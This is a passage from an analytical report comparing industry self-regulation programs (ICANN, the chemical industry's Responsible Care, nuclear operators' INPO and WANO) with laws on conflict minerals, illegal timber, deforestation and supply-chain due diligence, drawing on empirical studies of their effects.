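Independent review was slower. In 2020 the registrar Namecheap challenged ICANN's decision to remove the price caps. Almost three years later, the arbitrators found that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness in making that decision.

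### Industry influence, delay and content

Nearly all of ICANN's income comes from registries and registrars, mostly as fees on each name. These total about 45 cents for a typical one-year registration, so the 8.5 million blocklisted names would have brought in at most about $4 million of a budget of around $145 million. The industry's votes give it more influence than its fees do. Registries and registrars fill one of the two houses of the council that develops policy on generic names, and they can block a proposal if they are united. They also vote on changes to their own contracts.

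ICANN's supporters point out that the industry proposed the 2024 rules itself. But SIDN's *Vote on inclusion of DNS abuse provisions in new ICANN contracts* describes the vote as a choice of self-regulation under growing government pressure. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett would expect firms to behave this way when they fear a law. The rules also left out measures that critics wanted. Cole (2024), in *Attacking DNS Abuse*, asked for ICANN's staff to have more power to pursue the worst registrars without waiting for complaints.

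The process is also slow. A council team began studying gaps in the abuse rules in 2021. One gap is that a registrar that confirms one name is malicious doesn't have to check the same customer's other names, even though criminals often buy hundreds at once. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) recommended work on a rule to require such checks, and on safeguards for new customers who want automated registration. The proposal on checks was still at an early stage in June 2026, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). ICANN's staff defend the procedure as the way to create uniform duties that ICANN can enforce. They also concede that its policies cannot regulate prices, even though low prices attract much of the abuse.

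ICANN's bylaws bar it from regulating content. This restriction is defensible because a registrar can't delete a single page, and governments would soon ask an organization with power over content to silence their opponents. Critics still consider it an excuse when a site is plainly fraudulent. ICANN has kept to this position under pressure. In March 2022 it refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russia's .ru domain, replying that it has to remain neutral and that its mission does not include punishing countries.

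### An unusual source of power

A registrar that leaves ICANN can no longer register .com names, while a forest company can leave the FSC for a rival label and Citi could leave the Equator Principles and go on lending. The root file is an exception to Vermeer's argument that physical assets are much easier to govern than nonphysical ones. Anyone can copy it, but a different version is of little use unless nearly everyone else adopts it. Few industries depend on a single resource of this kind, and it is an open question whether chips or cloud computing could play a similar part for AI.

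Internet users also want the coordination that ICANN provides. A logging company may be better off if the FSC disappears, but a registrar would have far less to sell if a .com name led to different sites in different countries. ICANN's authority is therefore strongest in keeping names unique, where everyone benefits. Some sellers profit from phishing, so ICANN's efforts to stop it rely on authority it gained by keeping names unique.

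The US government chose ICANN and backed it for eighteen years, so ICANN also did not have to compete with other private bodies for that authority. During those years, the operators of root servers, registries and networks built their systems around its file. By 2016 they had little reason to switch to another, and the contract could expire without making any websites unreachable.

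## Industry safety programs in chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical and nuclear industries each set up a safety program after one company's accident damaged the whole industry and made stricter laws more likely. Neither program had anything to withhold from companies that broke the rules, as ICANN has with its control over .com names, and neither offers a label that consumers look for. The chemical program, Responsible Care, does not seem to have reduced pollution, though it may have prevented accidents in its early years. The nuclear program probably made reactors safer, but nobody can say by how much.

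### A code without outside checks

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

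The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. They accepted ten principles, such as promptly reporting hazards to officials and the public, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company should organize without setting targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

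Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes.

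In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996. When the group repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

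### Pollution and accidents before certification

American plants must report their toxic releases to the government each year, so King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its line of business. When the program began, its members' emissions were higher relative to this benchmark than those of other companies. Responsible Care attracted companies that needed a better reputation, whereas forest certification in Mexico had attracted forests already in good condition.

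Members improved more slowly than non-members against the same benchmark from 1990 to 1996, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, chance could explain the difference, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during those years.

King and Lenox also compared the two groups' total emissions before and after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. The gap was still statistically significant when they compared each company with itself. They suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have made their cheapest cuts already. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible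 Care had not caused.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove the selection effect with instrumental variables. One instrument relied on the fact that a company joins with all its plants at once. If local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey persuades Dow to join, its Louisiana plant joins too, although that pressure gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. This one is less convincing because longstanding members may differ from other companies in ways that affect pollution.

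The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel nearly four years of the average decline, and raised pollution intensity by 15.1%. An earlier draft covered 2,735 plants, and its 95% interval for the effect on air pollution per employee ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The size of the harm evidently depends on the sample and the method, so the 15.9% figure deserves caution. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

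The same two researchers got the opposite result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they used matching instead, the figure was 0.66 accidents, or about 15% if the starting rate was the same. The program may have improved safety, but by a very uncertain amount. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. The benefit may have come early, or non-members may have caught up because of a 1992 federal rule on process safety.

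A plausible reason why members would prevent accidents but not cut pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

### What certification added

The law gradually came to require most of what Responsible Care required. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the program went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. In 2002, after intense debate among its members, the association decided to require certification by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years.

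The industry cited these changes in its defense. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Terry Yosie, the association's vice president for Responsible Care, replied to Lenox that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, that a new security program included outside verification, and that the Johannesburg summit on sustainable development had recognized Responsible Care. Yosie had a point about the changes, since King and Lenox's data ended in 1996, but the summit's recognition does not show whether the program reduced emissions.

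Later studies tested whether certification helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both used difference-in-differences and allowed for selection. Their data end three years after the deadline for the first certificates, so the studies could have missed a slow improvement.

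The auditors' criteria may explain these results. In a 2013 draft, Vidovic and colleagues describe certification as proof that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and tracking its progress toward them. Certification sets no limit on emissions, so a company with an excellent system can be certified even if its goals are modest.

Members benefited in other ways. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that federal workplace inspectors made fewer, and possibly more lenient, planned visits to them, meaning visits not triggered by a plant's recent performance. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its program. For pollution, Responsible Care seems to have served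 as cover, giving members a better reputation and lighter inspection. If the early results on accidents are right, that verdict is too harsh for the program as a whole.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it.

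About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each site. They watch operators at work, examine equipment and compare what they find with earlier visits. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but lets chief executives see how their plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know it is badly run.

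The grades can also affect a company's insurance. Utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they share the cost of one another's accidents. In 1984 the insurer required Philadelphia Electric to show it every INPO evaluation of the company's reactors as a condition of coverage.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can fine a company or close its plant. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

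### Peach Bottom

INPO recognized early that Philadelphia Electric was running its Peach Bottom plant badly, but it could not make the company fix the problems. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out this history in a letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988) and accepted that the company's responses had been inadequate.

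After visiting the plant in December 1984, INPO's inspectors told the chief executive that its performance was declining. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave it the lowest grade. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent another team and met him privately. The NRC was also applying pressure, and in June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors. That autumn INPO inspected the plant again and raised its grade to 4.

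On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after General Electric engineers reported that operators were sleeping on duty. The utility had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional, and they had first complained to its managers without success. Witnesses later described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber band fights. INPO had raised the plant's grade less than five months earlier, evidently without learning of any of this, presumably because operators stay awake while inspectors are watching.

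INPO had more influence once the plant was shut and the company needed permission to restart it. INPO formed a panel of industry advisers at the chief executive's request. But the company at first refused when INPO asked in December to read its interviews with witnesses. In his letter, Pate blamed senior management, called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a watchdog group.

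King and Lenox mention a case in which the NRC ordered a shutdown after INPO disclosed its assessment. At Peach Bottom, the NRC ordered the shutdown nine months before INPO's letter. INPO's judgment later helped force out the company's leaders.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. By INPO's account, the typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and by 2010 it usually went a whole year without doing so. In 1980 the country's reactors produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have by running constantly at full power. Since the early 2000s they have produced about 90%.

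Rees credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, and the method he describes could well have done so, but the trend alone can't establish that. Nearly every operator joined at once, which leaves no comparison group, a problem that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note for self-regulation in concentrated industries. Plants could also have improved because the NRC tightened its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and unexpected shutdowns cost owners money. Researchers could check whether badly graded plants improved faster than others, but INPO keeps the grades confidential, and some plants with unusually bad grades would improve by chance anyway.

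Fewer shutdowns do not guarantee that a plant is safe from catastrophe. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's published performance indicators for the plant had given no warning.

### Why the two programs differed

In both industries, one company's accident could hurt all the others. Nash studied environmental codes written by American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public or government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Companies' desire to protect themselves from this shared risk can explain why they create a program, but not why one program works better than another.

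Nuclear companies depended more on each other's safety than chemical companies did. Another meltdown might have closed every reactor in the country, while a chemical company loses little if a competitor is slow to cut its emissions. King and Lenox add that a chemical association can protect its members by improving the public's opinion of them rather than improving their conduct. That approach would hardly work for the nuclear industry after a second meltdown.

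INPO also had an easier group to organize. It had a few dozen members, mostly utilities with local monopolies at the time, so they could share methods without helping a competitor. Chemical companies compete with one another, and most did not belong to the association.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Responsible Care later brought in outsiders, with no detectable effect on emissions or accidents, so inspectors' knowledge and power probably matter more than their independence. INPO's inspectors are industry insiders, but they know how to run a reactor and watch others do it, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores them. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI companies from nuclear power and aviation, and likewise addresses its recommendations to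 regulators as well as industry groups.

### The world association

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 showed that a nuclear accident in one country could harm operators in others. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It adopted much of INPO's method, sending teams from other companies and countries to review plants and keeping their reports confidential. The world's commercial nuclear operators belong to WANO, but no world regulator backs it, so its influence depends on national authorities and on each operator's willingness to listen.

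Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how people ran a plant, not on whether its design could withstand a rare flood, a gap like the one that left Rana Plaza's structure unchecked. Japan's nuclear regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, had not made the company build a higher seawall. In October 2011, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

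## Turning voluntary standards on minerals, timber and due diligence into law

INPO could count on a regulator that already had power over every reactor. With minerals, timber and factory labor, private rules and campaigns often came first, and legislators attached legal duties to the same problems later. They have used three routes:

- **Disclosure.** A company must report what it found out about its supply chain, but it may go on buying from anyone.
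- **A ban.** Nobody may sell a product that someone obtained illegally, however many checks the seller made.
- **Due diligence.** A company must look for risks and respond to them, and an authority or a court judges whether it did enough. A private certificate can support the company's case but doesn't decide it.

Some laws combine two of these, but none gives a private label the force of a Kimberley Process certificate, which lets a parcel of diamonds clear customs.

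| Law | Main duty | Weight of private audits and labels | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 | Report on the origin of four minerals | Support the company's inquiry | In force, but SEC staff do not recommend enforcing the due diligence part |
| EU conflict minerals regulation | Importers check their sources of the same minerals | The European Commission can recognize a scheme, but importers stay responsible | In force |
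| US Lacey Act | Do not trade in illegally harvested wood | May help show that a buyer took care | In force |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | Do not sell goods from illegal production or newly cleared forest, and file a statement | One item in the risk assessment | Applies from 30 December 2026 |
| French vigilance law | Publish a plan to prevent harm and carry it out | Left to the courts | In force |
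| German supply chain act | Check own operations and direct suppliers | Support the company's case | In force, with enforcement narrowed since 2025 |
| EU due diligence directive | Find and prevent harm in the supply chain | Support the company's case | Companies must comply from July 2029 |

### Conflict minerals and the duty to disclose

Congress passed Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to reduce the income that armed groups fighting in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) drew from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. Phone makers use tantalum in capacitors and tin in solder. The law ordered the SEC to make publicly traded companies report on these minerals, but it doesn't forbid anyone to buy them from the DRC. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

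The maker of a laptop that contains all four minerals must first make a reasonable inquiry into which countries they came from. If it has reason to believe that some came from the DRC or a neighboring country, and not from scrap, it must investigate further and file a longer report. The US Government Accountability Office's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) estimates that 94% of the companies that investigated further followed guidance from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

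The laptop maker never buys ore, so it depends on private tools to trace its minerals. It sends its suppliers a questionnaire designed by an industry group, the Responsible Minerals Initiative. Those suppliers question their own suppliers, and so on, until someone names the smelters that turned the ore into metal. Few enough smelters process these minerals that the initiative can have them audited and list those that meet its standard. The smelters rely on schemes that tag bags of ore at the mine. The SEC accepted this arrangement. A company could generally believe a smelter's claims about origin if an independent audit under a recognized industry program had found the smelter conflict-free. Section 1502 therefore increased demand for private audits but added no public inspectors.

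### The free speech ruling and the SEC's retreat

The original rule required a company to state publicly when it had not found a product to be "DRC conflict free". The National Association of Manufacturers sued. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but decided that requiring this statement violated the constitutional right to free speech. American law lets the government require plain facts on a label, such as ingredients. The judges thought that "conflict free" carried a moral judgment, and that a company forced to say its product was not conflict free would in effect be accusing itself of paying for a war.

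The ruling removed the part of the rule that shoppers could most easily have understood. It also led SEC staff to announce that a company no longer needed an independent audit of its due diligence unless it chose to call a product conflict free. Few companies had reason to make that claim. Of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven submitted such an audit.

After the final judgment in April 2017, the staff went further and said they would not recommend enforcement against a company that described only its first inquiry into where its minerals came from and left out its due diligence. This guidance does not bind the commission, which could bring a case anyway. The law firm Skadden's guide, *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), confirms that the guidance was still in effect nine years later. Companies must still make the first inquiry in good faith and disclose what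 they find.

### What companies could say about origin

The number of filers fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022. Some companies had merged or left the stock market, and people in the industry said others no longer expected the SEC to punish them. Yet most companies that kept filing did more than the SEC was enforcing. GAO estimated from a random sample of 100 filings that 94% of the companies that filed in 2023 had carried out due diligence. One industry source told GAO that companies kept reporting because they feared losing business.

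An estimated 62% of the companies that did due diligence still could not determine where their minerals came from. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the previous year's filings put the figure at 53%, but the samples were small enough that the increase could be due to chance. Only 15% could determine whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them reported that the minerals had not.

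A laptop maker may have to trace its minerals through about 1,000 suppliers in several tiers. A circuit board supplier may list the smelters behind everything it makes, including products it never sold to the laptop maker. Smelters also treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit programs publish only a combined list of countries for all the smelters they cover. The laptop maker may then know that every smelter on its list passed an audit, but not whether its own tin came from the DRC.

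The tags can also be wrong. In 2022 Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let ore enter the trade tagged as coming from approved mines when it came from unapproved ones, including some that armed groups occupied.

### Whether violence fell in eastern Congo

Armed groups often earn money by taxing miners. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a stationary bandit to explain why a law aimed at this income might backfire. A group that expects to tax a mine for years has some reason to protect the miners from other attackers. If buyers stop purchasing the ore, the group loses this income and may do better by robbing nearby villages. Data up to 2012 fit this theory, since armed groups became more likely to loot and to attack civilians after the law passed.

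*The Dodd-Frank Act’s Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly others reacted to the law. President Joseph Kabila banned small-scale mining in eastern Congo from September 2010 to March 2011. In 2011, two coalitions of electronics companies stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their ore had no link to the conflict. The first SEC filings came three years later. The early studies therefore measured a sudden loss of buyers, which the law helped to cause but did not require.

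Later studies, several of which GAO summarizes, mostly agree that conflict increased where people mined gold, but they disagree about the other three minerals. Stoop and colleagues found in 2018 that the law increased battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines. Bloem estimated in 2023 that the law had roughly doubled the probability of conflict in the DRC through 2016. He also found that employment at tantalum, tin and tungsten mines had fallen by 42 to 51%, which may have made it easier for armed groups to recruit. Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that, after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories where people mined those three minerals but more likely where they mined gold.

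Gold was the weak point in the law because it is easy to smuggle and melt down. Most Congolese gold goes to jewelry markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the SEC's rule doesn't cover. An armed group that lost its income from tin could move to a gold field and sell to buyers who required no paperwork.

Rockmore and colleagues compared violence in the territories most exposed to the law with violence in less exposed ones, before and after July 2010, using data up to 2022. In an exposed territory with an average number of gold mines, violence became 69% more likely. They found no significant overall effect linked to tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. They work for the US federal government, and their data, period and method closely match those of the GAO report, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence.

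Their disagreement with Baik and colleagues is largely about when the law took effect. Baik's data start in 2010 and treat 2014 as the turning point, so the "before" period consists of years when buyers had already left. Suppose violence around tin mines rose after 2010 and subsided after 2014. Baik's method would then show an improvement, while Rockmore's might show little change over the whole period. Both could be right if tagging and audits let legal trade resume after the first shock had driven it away. GAO also found less violence in exposed territories with the fewest and the most tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, which gives Baik's result some support. (The text of the 2026 paper describes these differences as increases, but the estimates in its table are negative.)

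The M23 rebellion makes the law's effect on violence harder to isolate. M23, an armed group that Rwanda allegedly supports, captured the capital of North Kivu in 2012. North Kivu is among the provinces most exposed to the law, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the rebellion's violence to the law. Rockmore and colleagues allowed for a separate trend in each territory, and their estimate for gold barely changed, but a steady trend can't fully account for a sudden war. The SEC also disputed some of GAO's findings and methods. Several teams have linked the law to more violence around gold mines, though their data overlap, and none of these studies found that it made the DRC as a whole more peaceful.

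Conditions at the other mines may still have improved. IPIS researchers visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, soldiers or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines and 55% of the gold mines. Tagging may explain part of the difference, but gold is also more tempting to steal. UN experts reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and six months later M23 and other groups controlled the mineral trade there.

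### The European rule for importers

The EU's regulation on the same four minerals has applied since January 2021. It covers conflict areas anywhere in the world, so it gives buyers less reason to avoid Congo in particular. It puts the duty on companies that import ore and metal, not on laptop sellers. An importer of tin usually knows its smelter and can get answers that a laptop maker can't. The European Commission can recognize an industry scheme as equivalent to the OECD's guidance, but the importer remains responsible for its own checks.

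This design leaves a large gap because the regulation doesn't cover metal that enters Europe inside finished products, such as a laptop assembled in Asia. It also exempts importers below set volumes.

### Wood that broke a foreign law

The United States banned trade in illegal timber in 2008, when Congress extended the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, to wood and other plants. Anyone who trades in wood harvested in violation of a foreign country's law now also breaks American law. If a Peruvian logger cuts cedar outside his permit, the US government can seize the wood from an American furniture maker that knew nothing about it. Fines and prison sentences depend on what the buyer knew, or would have known with due care. Importers must also declare the species of the wood and the country where it grew.

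A buyer may offer a forest label as evidence of due care, but the label does not make illegal wood legal.

The best-known case concerns Lumber Liquidators, a large American flooring retailer. In 2013 the Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, traced some of its oak through a Chinese manufacturer to illegal logging in the Russian Far East. Prosecutors later said that Russian permits had been reused so often that the company's imports alone exceeded the legal harvest by more than 800%. Each shipment could have come with a genuine permit, so only adding up the volumes would reveal the fraud. In October 2015 the company pleaded guilty to a customs felony and four misdemeanors under the Lacey Act. It paid about $13 million and had to follow a compliance plan during five years of probation.

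Customs records don't mark wood as illegal, so researchers have to infer the law's effect. The economist Jeffrey Prestemon analyzed American imports of hardwood lumber and plywood before and after the 2008 amendment. He found that imports from countries suspected of exporting much illegal wood tended to fall in quantity and rise in price. The American housing market was collapsing at the time, which would also have reduced imports. But weak demand lowers prices, so the price increase suggests that the law had restricted supply.

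Estimates of illegal timber imports usually assume that a certain share of each exporting country's timber is illegal. Suppose experts put that share at 40% for one country, and the United States cuts its purchases from that country from 100,000 cubic meters to 80,000. The standard calculation shows illegal imports falling by 8,000 cubic meters, from 40,000 to 32,000. The true reduction would be 20,000 if American buyers dropped only illegal suppliers, and zero if they dropped only small, law-abiding sawmills that couldn't handle the paperwork.

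### Why a forest label never exempted an importer

The EU Timber Regulation, which applied from March 2013, banned illegal wood and required due diligence. The company that first sold the wood in the EU had to find out the species, origin and supplier, assess the risk that the wood was illegal, and reduce any risk that was more than negligible.

Two government-issued documents established in advance that timber was legal. One was a license from a country with a timber agreement with the EU, which Indonesia began to issue in 2016. The other was a permit under the treaty on trade in endangered species. An FSC certificate counted only as one item in the risk assessment. Partiti (2023), in *Human Rights Due Diligence and Evolution of Voluntary Sustainability Standards*, describes the certificate as evidence of low risk, but evidence that an authority could reject. Certified companies were disappointed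 that the money they had spent guaranteed neither legal compliance nor access to the European market.

The lawmakers had good reason not to exempt certified timber automatically, since a certified company can still trade in illegal wood, as Holzindustrie Schweighofer did. An exemption would also have given importers a reason to stop checking once they saw a label, and made false certificates more valuable. A corrupt ministry can issue false licenses too, but the EU could negotiate with a government over its controls and suspend the agreement if they failed.

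Courts were just as cautious about other private documents. In 2016 a Swedish court ruled that an importer of teak from Myanmar could not rely on paperwork from that country's timber trade federation, because the paperwork did not adequately show who had harvested the trees and under what rules.

The European Commission reviewed the regulation in 2021 and found some benefit but uneven enforcement among member states. Officials struggled to prove that an importer's checks were inadequate because the law described a process and left much of the detail to the company. A prosecutor under the Lacey Act must instead prove that someone broke a foreign law, which may require evidence from a distant forest.

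### The EU Deforestation Regulation and its delays

A ban on illegal wood does not stop landowners from clearing forest legally. The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace the Timber Regulation, therefore bars goods from land deforested after 31 December 2020, even if local law allowed the clearing. *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, lists the seven commodities the regulation covers (cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood), along with products such as chocolate and furniture.

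Before selling coffee, an importer must collect the coordinates of the land where it grew, assess the risks, and file a statement. Customs officers need the statement's reference number to clear the shipment. Officials can check the coordinates against satellite images without relying on the exporter's auditor. Certificates keep the limited role they had under the Timber Regulation.

The EU sorts producing countries by risk, as HotNews.ro's *30 decembrie 2026* (2026) explains. Each year, national authorities must inspect at least 1% of the companies that source from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones. The first list, published in May 2025, classed only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia as high-risk. Brazil and Indonesia were classed as standard-risk.

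The law was due to apply from 30 December 2024. Exporting countries and companies complained that they were not ready, and the EU postponed it twice, by a year each time. Large and medium-sized companies must now comply from 30 December 2026, and most small ones from 30 June 2027. The later date does not apply to small companies' products that the Timber Regulation already covered, according to Rzeczpospolita's *EUDR. Coraz mniej czasu na uporządkowanie łańcucha dostaw*.

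Lawmakers and officials have also kept changing the law's content. Miljö & Utveckling's *EU ändrar i EUDR* describes a revised product list published in September 2026. The Commission added coffee extracts and many chemicals made from palm oil, effective from the end of 2027, and removed hides and leather, though beef is still covered. It argued that hides are worth little compared with meat, so European buyers have limited power to demand information from suppliers. It also conceded that the removal could leave gaps and shift the risk of deforestation, and it plans to reconsider leather in 2030.

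Enforcement depends on national governments. Ireland's bill, still a draft in early December 2026, proposes fines of up to €10 million or 4% of a company's EU turnover. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported in October that large palm oil companies were at risk of violations.

### France, Germany and the EU directive

The French vigilance law of March 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each must publish and carry out a plan to identify and prevent serious harm to people and the environment in its own operations and at its regular suppliers. A court may later hold the company to the plan it wrote, much as some recent AI laws bind developers to their own safety frameworks.

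Parliament had included fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because the law defined the duties too vaguely. No agency enforces the law. A union or NGO can send the company a formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order improvements. Victims can also sue for damages if they can show that a breach caused their losses.

These lawsuits can take years. In the first, filed in 2019, NGOs sued Total, now TotalEnergies, over an oil project in Uganda and a pipeline through Tanzania. The parties spent two years arguing over which court should hear the case. In February 2023 a Paris judge dismissed it, mainly because the NGOs' complaints had changed too much since their formal notice, and did not decide whether the plan was adequate.

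A union had more success against La Poste, the postal group, over undocumented workers at subcontractors that handled its parcels. In December 2023 a Paris court found the group's map of risks too general to show where the serious dangers were. It ordered a more precise map and better procedures for assessing subcontractors, but declined to order specific protective measures. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2025. So far it has been easier to win a better plan in court than a specific change in working conditions.

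A government agency enforces Germany's due diligence act, which has applied since 2023 to companies with 3,000 or more employees in the country and since 2024 to those with 1,000 or more. The agency can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. A clothing brand must routinely check its direct suppliers, but it need not investigate a cotton farm further down the chain unless it has specific indications of harm. The act created no new right to damages, so it would not have given the families of the Ali Enterprises fire victims a new claim against KiK. In September 2025 the cabinet approved a bill to abolish the annual reporting requirement and restrict fines to serious violations, and the agency stopped reviewing companies' reports.

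The EU directive of 2024 was more ambitious. It covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and required them to look for harm well beyond their direct suppliers. A company could use industry programs and outside auditors to meet its duties, but it remained liable if they failed.

Business groups and several governments attacked the directive as a burden on European industry. The EU postponed it, and in December 2025 negotiators agreed to deep cuts, which became law early in 2026. The directive now applies only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. The changes also removed its common rule on civil liability and its requirement for climate plans, and capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover. Governments have until July 2028 to write it into national law, so companies have no duties under it yet.

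There is little evidence on whether the French and German laws improved conditions for workers. Researchers could test this using the laws' size thresholds, for example by comparing factories that supply companies just above the French threshold of 5,000 employees with those that supply companies just below it. But many factories supply both, which would hide part of any effect.

### What happened to the private schemes

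Law has seldom replaced private schemes outright. Section 1502 gave smelter audits and mine tagging a much larger market. Partiti found that timber laws in the EU, the United States, Australia and South Korea led private standards to align their requirements on legality. The schemes thus came to provide some of the evidence that wood met the law.

Due diligence laws could still weaken certification. Partiti, who interviewed managers at six schemes as well as NGO representatives, reports concern about companies' own sourcing programs. A chocolate maker can set its own terms for a program covering all its cocoa, without giving NGOs a say or using an independent auditor. Evidence suggests that such programs have displaced certification in cocoa. If an authority accepts them as due diligence, the law will have replaced a flawed external check with an internal one. Some NGOs also no longer want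 to defend certification. Greenpeace International, a founding member of the FSC, left the organization in 2018.

Section 1502 comes closest to having reduced a standard to paperwork, since most companies that investigated still couldn't identify where their minerals came from. But it also changed what companies bought, and some of that change did harm. The law gives companies no credit for choosing a well-run Congolese mine, so the easiest way to file a clean report is to buy elsewhere, which hurts honest miners as well as armed groups.

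There is better evidence that the Lacey Act changed buying in a useful way. An importer that ignores the law can lose its goods and face prosecution, even if it has completed a form. But the evidence is about trade and does not show how many trees the law saved.

### Less demanding buyers

Trade can easily bypass a law when other buyers ask fewer questions, as happened with Congolese gold. UN experts reported in 2019 that smugglers moved most of the gold from small mines through neighboring countries, usually to Dubai. Similarly, Chatham House concluded in a 2015 review that growing demand for timber in China and other emerging economies had offset part of the progress against illegal logging. A Chinese forest law that took effect in July 2020 now bans the country's companies from knowingly buying or processing illegal wood.

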